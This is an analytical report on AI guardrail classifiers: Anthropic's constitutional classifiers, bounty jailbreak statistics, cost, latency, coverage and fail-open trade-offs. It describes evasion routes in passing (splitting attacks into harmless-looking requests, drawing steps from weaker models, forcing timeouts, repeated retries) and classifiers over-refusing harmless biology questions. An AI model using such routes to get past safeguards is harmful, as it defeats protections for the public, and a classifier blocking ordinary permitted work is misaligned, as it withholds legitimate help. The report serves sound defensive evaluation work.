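Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final system. This is close to the 0.83% calculated from the relative figures (3.5% of the original 23.7%).

This is only a rough check, because 23.7% is the 2025 system's overhead. The 2026 study's baseline used a smaller output classifier and guarded a different model, so its overhead was probably not exactly 23.7%.

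The 1% overhead also depends on the guarded model. Anthropic reports this figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4, but the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet is the smaller of the two product lines, so the same classifier would probably add a higher percentage of overhead to it.

A compute figure also doesn't include all the overhead of running a probe. If Anthropic's servers lost 4.8% of their output, as the server in Alfano and colleagues' test did, that loss would be several times the stated overhead.

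### Refusals in production

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38-point rise in 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The older figure is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 whole conversations, while the newer one is the share of individual queries that the classifiers flagged in a month of live traffic. The older sample is also too small to measure a rate of 0.05%, which would amount to two or three refusals.

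A better comparison uses the production figures for the four systems. The refusal rate fell by 32% from the first to the last, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system refuses more than the two before it, and would refuse about 500 in a million requests, compared with 360 for the text cascade. One possible reason is that the probe, which flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did, now determines over half of the final score.

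Even this comparison is imperfect, because the figures for the earlier systems come from their first week in use, while the final figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking it. The users and the guarded models also changed between measurements. All four rates include requests that were actually harmful, so they are slightly higher than the false positive rates.

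### Few vulnerabilities, wide intervals

The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. The next table gives the counts, with 95% intervals that treat discoveries as rare, independent events (a Poisson distribution).

| System | Guarded model | Attempts | Vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
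| Input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Text cascade | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Probe and classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

All four intervals overlap. If the first and last systems were equally robust, a difference this large in the last one's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the text cascade. Anthropic's statement that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half therefore has little statistical support by itself.

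Together, the three later systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, a rate 2.3 times lower than the first system's. If the systems were equally robust, a gap this large in favour of the later ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and a gap this large in either direction about 9% of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging prompts and replies together made the system more robust.

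The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the later systems by robustness. At the text cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The upper end of the final system's interval is 1.5 times the rate measured for the first system, so the final system could still be moderately less robust than the first.

These intervals understate the uncertainty because the attempts are not independent. The final campaign's 198,000 attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two attempts per minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. Sending more variations lowers the rate per attempt without making the system safer.

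The rules also changed for the last two systems. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the scoring criteria. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The net effect of these changes is unknown. Better information and higher rewards should have made discoveries more frequent, but participants also no longer needed credits to send requests, which may have encouraged more attempts per discovery.

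The time needed to find an attack is also inconclusive, because participants reported an average of 33 hours for the high-risk vulnerabilities in the text cascade and 30 hours for the single one in the final system.

Universal jailbreaks are the most serious failures. Participants found four against the first system, one against the exchange classifier and none against the final system, counting only attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But at the rate found for the first system, a campaign as short as the final system's would find none about a third of the time.

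A bounty program can also miss what more skilled attackers would find. No participant found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question past the text cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### The same design in later models

Anthropic has since applied the design to cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. The probe and a separate classifier then together determine whether to block it. On most Anthropic products, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic also offers Fable 5.1's weights with looser safeguards to vetted organisations,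 under the name Mythos 5.1.

These newer classifiers block harmless requests far more often than the CBRN system's rate of 0.05%, partly because Anthropic deliberately includes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than at any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

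The first biology classifier for Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, as a result, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. The company also checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous requests, but it published no recall figure. The reduction was large mainly because the first classifier blocked so much, and the new one still blocked professional questions about virology or toxicology.

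Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's own benchmark table also shows Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards. Operators who looked only at refusal rates in ordinary chat would not notice this loss.

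Outside testers had little success against Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on it without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers produced a working attack by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and getting the critical steps from a weaker model. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time is poorly suited to stopping this. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 questions. These tests made so few requests that they could have missed weaknesses as rare as those in the CBRN campaigns, where each discovery took more than 50,000 attempts even against the first system.

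Fable 5.2, released in November, also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Neither the two announcements about Fable 5 nor the description of the cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1's system card gives the compute overhead. The overhead could well be higher than 1%, because so many people use these models for programming. If escalating 5.5% of traffic adds 1% to compute, a cyber probe that escalated 20% to a classifier of the same relative size would add about 3.6%.

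## How limits on delay, cost and false alarms set the level of safety

An operator deploying a guardrail model faces three limits: how long users will wait, how much the checks may cost, and how many harmless requests may be blocked. Operators with heavy traffic and plenty of labelled data can sometimes meet all three with a small fine-tuned model. Others have to give something up, such as checks on replies or on older parts of a conversation. Some products omit such checks by default, and even a classifier with an excellent benchmark score provides no protection on traffic it doesn't check.

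### Coverage times recall

The protection that a guardrail achieves depends on how much traffic it checks as well as how accurate it is:

achieved protection = *c* × *r*(*f*)

Here *c* is the share of traffic that the guardrail checks in time to block, and *r*(*f*) is the guardrail's recall at the false positive rate *f* that the operator permits. The formula assumes that harmful requests are as likely to be checked as harmless ones.

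In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million requests a day and can spend $20 a day on checking them. A small classifier costs $10 per million checks and a large one costs $40. At the permitted false positive rate, the small one has a recall of 70% and the large one 95%.

| Plan | Cost per day | Share checked | Recall on checked traffic | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on everything | $10 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
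| Large classifier on a random half | $20 | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, with a quarter escalated | $20 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

A classifier that checks a random half of the traffic can stop at most half the harm, however accurate it is. The cascade does best because the second $10 is spent on the most suspicious quarter of requests, which contains 95% of the harm in this example. DoorDash followed the same reasoning when it switched from running a language model on every message to using a cascade.

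Random checks are more useful for finding abusive accounts than for blocking requests. If an account sends five harmful requests and each has an independent 47.5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 96%. The operator can then suspend the account, although some harmful answers will already have gone out.

Unlike the budget, the delay limit rules out some classifiers altogether, because a service that has to decide within 200 ms cannot use a 900 ms check for blocking.

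### A 200-millisecond limit at Airbnb

The rental platform Airbnb uses a classifier to check content against its policy on pricing and payment transparency before publishing it. The classifier runs thousands of times a minute and must return a score within 200 ms. A false alarm keeps legitimate content off the site. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha, November 2026) compares the classifier with open and commercial models on 10,000 weighted examples held out from training. Gibson and Elmalaha work at Airbnb, which built the classifier with its own fine-tuning framework.

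The classifier is based on Gemma4-E2B, an open model with 2 billion effective parameters. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples raised its F1 from 0.563 to 0.902, while its median latency stayed at 35 ms. Its 99th-percentile latency was about 85 ms, well within the limit.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900 ms at the median and several seconds at the 99th percentile, even at a low reasoning setting. More reasoning did not make them meaningfully more accurate. Replacing the 400-word prompt with a detailed 2,700-word one raised the F1 of the commercial generative models by one to three points, bringing them roughly level with the fine-tuned classifier. The models that were fast enough for Airbnb gained little from the longer prompt and remained far behind the classifier.

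The fine-tuned model also lets Airbnb adjust the balance between missed violations and false alarms by moving a threshold. GPT-6.1 Sol returns only a verdict, so Airbnb would have to rewrite the prompt and test it again to change that balance. With a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, GPT-6.1 Sol would catch 960 of every 1,000 violations and wrongly flag about 211 legitimate items. A classifier with precision and recall both at 0.90, which has almost the same F1 as Airbnb's model, would catch 900 and wrongly flag 100.

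For each model that outputs a score, Gibson and Elmalaha report the best F1 it reached at any threshold on the test set. This favours their classifier over models that return a single verdict, but probably only slightly, given 10,000 examples. F1 alone also doesn't determine the false positive rate. With precision and recall both at 0.90, the rate would be 0.1% if 1% of items broke the policy and 1.1% if 10% did.

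Whether a rented GPU or a commercial API costs less depends on traffic, because the GPU costs the same busy or idle, while the API charges for each token. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, or about 22,000 to 43,000 a day, the two frontier models cost less than the GPU. At 3,000 requests a minute, they would cost 100 to 200 times as much, which is consistent with the hundredfold difference that Gibson and Elmalaha report at Airbnb's volume. Their calculation assumes that 71% of input tokens qualify for the cheaper cached price, which favours the APIs.

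The calculation covers GPU rental and API fees, but not the work of labelling examples and maintaining a model. Renting a second GPU as a backup also doubles the break-even point. For a small team, self-hosting may therefore pay off only at several times the published figure.

These results are good evidence for one narrow policy with ample training data, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the test content came from the same task as the training examples. GuardChain's boosted trees lost more than half their F1 on attacks from unfamiliar sources. Gibson and Elmalaha themselves recommend a frontier model with a good prompt when traffic is low or the task changes from week to week.

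### Decision models and Red Hat's comparison

A decision model returns a choice, a score or a probability instead of generating text, so it avoids the delay of decoding. TypeSafe launched one called Jev in September 2026. In Airbnb's test, Jev was the most accurate of the models that responded in under 100 ms and needed no fine-tuning. At Airbnb's volume, it cost nearly five times as much as a GPU, and the detailed prompt quadrupled the cost because TypeSafe gives no discount for cached input.

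The price is tiny at low volumes. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) reports a cost of 32 cents for 9,081 product-matching decisions, which took 13 minutes. That is about 3.5 cents per thousand decisions, close to the 4 cents in *Jev-class models* (2026), a benchmark run and published by the small site Benchmark Heaven.

Product matching is not a safety task, and operators need to check the scores before relying on them. paddo points out that TypeSafe's launch tests measured agreement with GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 rather than correctness. TypeSafe had also not published a calibration curve, which would show whether items given a 10% probability of harm are harmful 10% of the time. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, with Hamel Husain, 2026) warns against accepting the default threshold of 0.50 without testing it on the task.

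In October 2026, Red Hat, a business software company, compared the safety performance, cost and latency of Jev with those of its own guardrails. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, with Rob Geada and Mac Misiura, 2026) compares the flexibility of a model that judges text from instructions with the reliability and portability of conventional guardrails. Portability matters to operators that cannot send users' text to another company. Because Red Hat was testing its own guardrails, a buyer should repeat the comparison on its own traffic, allowing each system the same false positive rate.

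### Safety against usability

The 2025 study *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* tested whether any guardrail can be safe, useful and fast at once. Kumar and colleagues work at Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and included its own products in the test. They define residual risk as the probability that harmful content passes, and usability loss as the probability that safe content gets blocked, together with the added delay. They hypothesize that reducing residual risk always makes the system less useful or less usable.

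The evaluation covered 22 set-ups, including open classifiers, commercial services and general-purpose language models with three kinds of prompt. It reports weighted F1, which makes errors look smaller than they are. If a test set contains only harmless prompts, an F1 of *F* means that the guardrail passed *F* ÷ (2 − *F*) of them, so a score of 0.82 means that it blocked 30%. For a set that contains only attacks, the same formula gives the share blocked.

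The table applies this conversion to SAGE, a collection of harmful prompts, and PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. This assumes that every prompt in SAGE is harmful and every prompt in PHTest is harmless.

| Guardrail | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Mean time on attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.5% | 0% | 0.07 s |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 82% | 15% | 0.05 s |
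| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 86% | 7% | 0.42 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed prompt | 94% | 8% | 0.59 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed prompt with reasoning | 97% | 30% | 1.86 s |

The detailed prompt raised the share of attacks Gemini caught by 8 percentage points and the share of harmless prompts it flagged by only 1 point. Reasoning raised the share of attacks caught by 3 points, but it also raised false alarms by 22 points and tripled the time. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms would use the detailed prompt without reasoning.

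Azure's result shows that a low false positive rate is meaningless without recall, because a filter that blocks almost nothing raises few false alarms. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails blocked too much when tested on a collection of role-play instructions for chatbots. Its F1 of 0.112 implies that it blocked about 94% of them, probably because many jailbreaks also tell the model to play a role.

A better classifier can improve safety without making a system slower or less usable. Enkrypt AI's service scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten test sets and was about seven times faster, and fine-tuning at Airbnb improved both safety and usability. Safety and usability trade off strictly only when an operator moves the threshold of a single classifier.

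There is more reason to doubt Enkrypt AI's ranking than the general pattern. The company assembled the long jailbreak prompts used in the test, and its own service scored a perfect 1.000 on them, while GPT-4o scored between 0.46 and 0.54. The language models tested are also several generations old, so their accuracy and speed are a poor guide to those of current models.

### What operators give up when a limit binds

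Checks on replies are easy to drop because an operator can check a prompt once but may have to check a streamed reply many times. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway (software that sits between an application and its AI models) that checks only inputs unless customers turn on output checks. Customers also choose how much of a reply the gateway collects before each check. A 500-token reply needs ten calls to the guardrail service at 50 tokens per check and two at 250, but the larger setting leaves harmful text undetected for longer.

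Operators can also reduce the context they send to the guardrail. In coding assistants, the same files and earlier messages may be checked again at every step. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* warns that this repetition, along with long outputs and many simultaneous users, can cause higher costs, delays and throttling errors, in which the service rejects calls because there are too many. Sending only new text avoids most of these problems but may miss harm that builds up over several turns. Uber's system has a different gap in coverage, because inputs over its length limit get no verdict from the model.

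Language coverage depends on how much an operator or supplier invests in data and testing. Microsoft trained and tested its Azure text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The filters can work in other languages, but the company warns that quality may vary and tells customers to run their own tests. It does not apply the filtering system to audio models such as Whisper.

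Average recall can hide a gap between languages. For example, a guardrail might catch 90% of harmful content in the languages it was trained on and 50% in the rest. If a fifth of the harmful traffic is in the other languages, overall recall is still 82%, but people who use those languages get little more than half the protection that other users get.

A system can also meet a delay limit by showing text before the check finishes, as NVIDIA's streaming software does by default. Bedrock normally holds back each part of a reply until the guardrail has checked it, but its asynchronous mode shows text immediately. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that the guardrail cannot mask personal data in this mode.

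Microsoft (2023) initially restricted its asynchronous filter to approved customers because users might see harmful passages that the ordinary filter would have stopped. Microsoft now offers it to all customers. The warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late, or roughly 170 English words. This delay may be acceptable for insults but not for a short password or a dangerous recipe. An operator measuring protection should count harmful passages that users see before the warning as misses, even if the guardrail flags them afterwards.

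Review after delivery can still prevent further abuse. Microsoft looks for patterns in how often and how severely a customer's traffic triggers its classifiers, and authorised employees may then examine the flagged content. But human review becomes expensive at high volume. With a million requests a day and a false positive rate of 0.1%, reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms a day. At one minute each, these alone would take almost 17 hours.

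### When the check times out

Every operator needs a rule for checks that fail or take too long. A system that fails open lets the text through unchecked, and one that fails closed blocks it. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide to using Amazon's guardrails with the AISIX gateway, gives an example that sets a time limit of 2,000 ms and fails closed. A separate setting lets the operator choose a different rule for replies.

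The choice can matter more than the classifier's own error rate. Suppose 1% of checks time out, and the classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 1.1% |

If timeouts happen at random, failing open looks better here because it barely lowers recall and avoids ten times as many false alarms as the classifier raises. But an attacker may be able to cause timeouts with very long prompts or, as with an overloaded cascade, a flood of requests.

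A small local classifier can take over when the main check is late, as in a cascade. Operators that fail open, letting requests through unchecked, should at least log those requests and review them later, since a sudden increase may be a sign of an attack.

### A laboratory, a small company and a single device

The three limits affect operators differently. A large AI laboratory can check all its traffic with a cascade that starts with a probe. Anthropic's overhead for this was about 1%, so cost need not prevent full coverage, at least for a narrow range of harms. False alarms then limit the laboratory more than cost does. If it handled a billion requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean blocking about a million harmless ones.

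A small company with 10,000 requests a day receives about seven a minute, well below Airbnb's break-even range. The next table compares the daily cost of two hosted models with that of a GPU server. It uses Benchmark Heaven's prices of $0.040 and $0.242 per thousand decisions for the hosted models, and $1.006 an hour for the server, the rate Majhi and colleagues used for GuardChain.

| Requests per day | Jev | GPT-5.6 Luna | One GPU server |
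|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.04 | $0.24 | $24 |
| 10,000 | $0.40 | $2.42 | $24 |
| 100,000 | $4 | $24 | $24 |
| 1,000,000 | $40 | $242 | $24 |

These figures are rough, because longer texts and policies would raise the API prices. Still, the small company can afford to check everything, and it can hide much of the delay by running the check while its chatbot generates a reply.

The small company's main difficulty is a lack of data. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, it receives about one harmful request a day and would need almost three years to collect 1,000. Airbnb, by comparison, had hundreds of thousands of training examples for a single policy. The small company therefore depends on someone else's classifier and has too few real harmful requests to measure that classifier's recall. But it can easily collect harmless requests and use them to set a threshold that keeps false alarms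 within its limit.

Someone who runs an open-weight chatbot at home pays no fee per check, but the guardrail has to share a device with the chatbot. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, an 8B guardrail model, needs about 8 GB of GPU memory even at 8 bits per weight, according to Traefik. On many computers that would leave too little room for the chatbot. A compressed guardrail or one that shares the chatbot's weights fits more easily, but each loses some speed or accuracy.

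The owner of a device can also switch off a guardrail that runs on it, so the guardrail cannot stop an owner who wants harmful answers, however much memory or computing power the device has. The provider also has no way to notice repeated abuse on a private device and suspend the account. The guardrail can still help people who want protection, such as parents who share a computer with a child, or a user whose chatbot reads web pages with hidden instructions.

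### Limits that money does not remove

More money can buy full coverage, spare GPUs for busy periods, labelled examples in more languages and human review. It helps much less when people disagree about what the guardrail should block. A psychiatrist's note that a patient denies suicidal thoughts contains the same words as a conversation about self-harm. A request for working exploit code may be routine in a security laboratory but alarming in a homework app. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) argues that fixed labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" cannot capture these differences, and recommends guardrails that read each product's policy.

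A written policy helps only if its writers have decided the difficult cases. If two trained reviewers apply the same policy and reach opposite verdicts, a larger classifier can only learn to imitate one of them. The operator must first either settle the rule or accept that some decisions will look wrong to reasonable people.

Some verdicts also depend on facts outside the text. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026, written with Daniel Nissani at Mozilla.ai) tests guardrails for chatbots that advise refugees and asylum seekers. A guardrail that reads only the conversation cannot check whether a recommended charity exists or a law is still in force. In the tests, such guardrails often approved answers they could not verify. They also gave different scores when the same policy was written in Farsi instead of English.

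Web search can supply some of the missing facts but adds delay and computation. In a session with 35 participants, verdicts with and without tools agreed 90% of the time. The result depended on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run and GPT-5 Nano only 0.2. In one case, a search revealed a factual error and changed the verdict from "pass" to "borderline". This is only early evidence that search improves safety, because the participants chose their own scenarios and agreement between the two modes does not show that either was right.

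Attackers limit safety in a different way, by adapting to the guardrail. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found no "silver bullet" among defences against prompt injection, whatever resources they required. A guardrail's recall on known attacks may therefore overstate its protection against new ones.

Even if a guardrail's recall stays constant, attackers can keep trying. If it stops 70% of attempts, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting at least one through in two independent attempts. Reaching a better than even chance takes 14 attempts at 95% recall and 69 at 99%. An automated attacker can make 69 attempts in minutes, so the last few points of recall help most when the operator also limits how often an account can retry.
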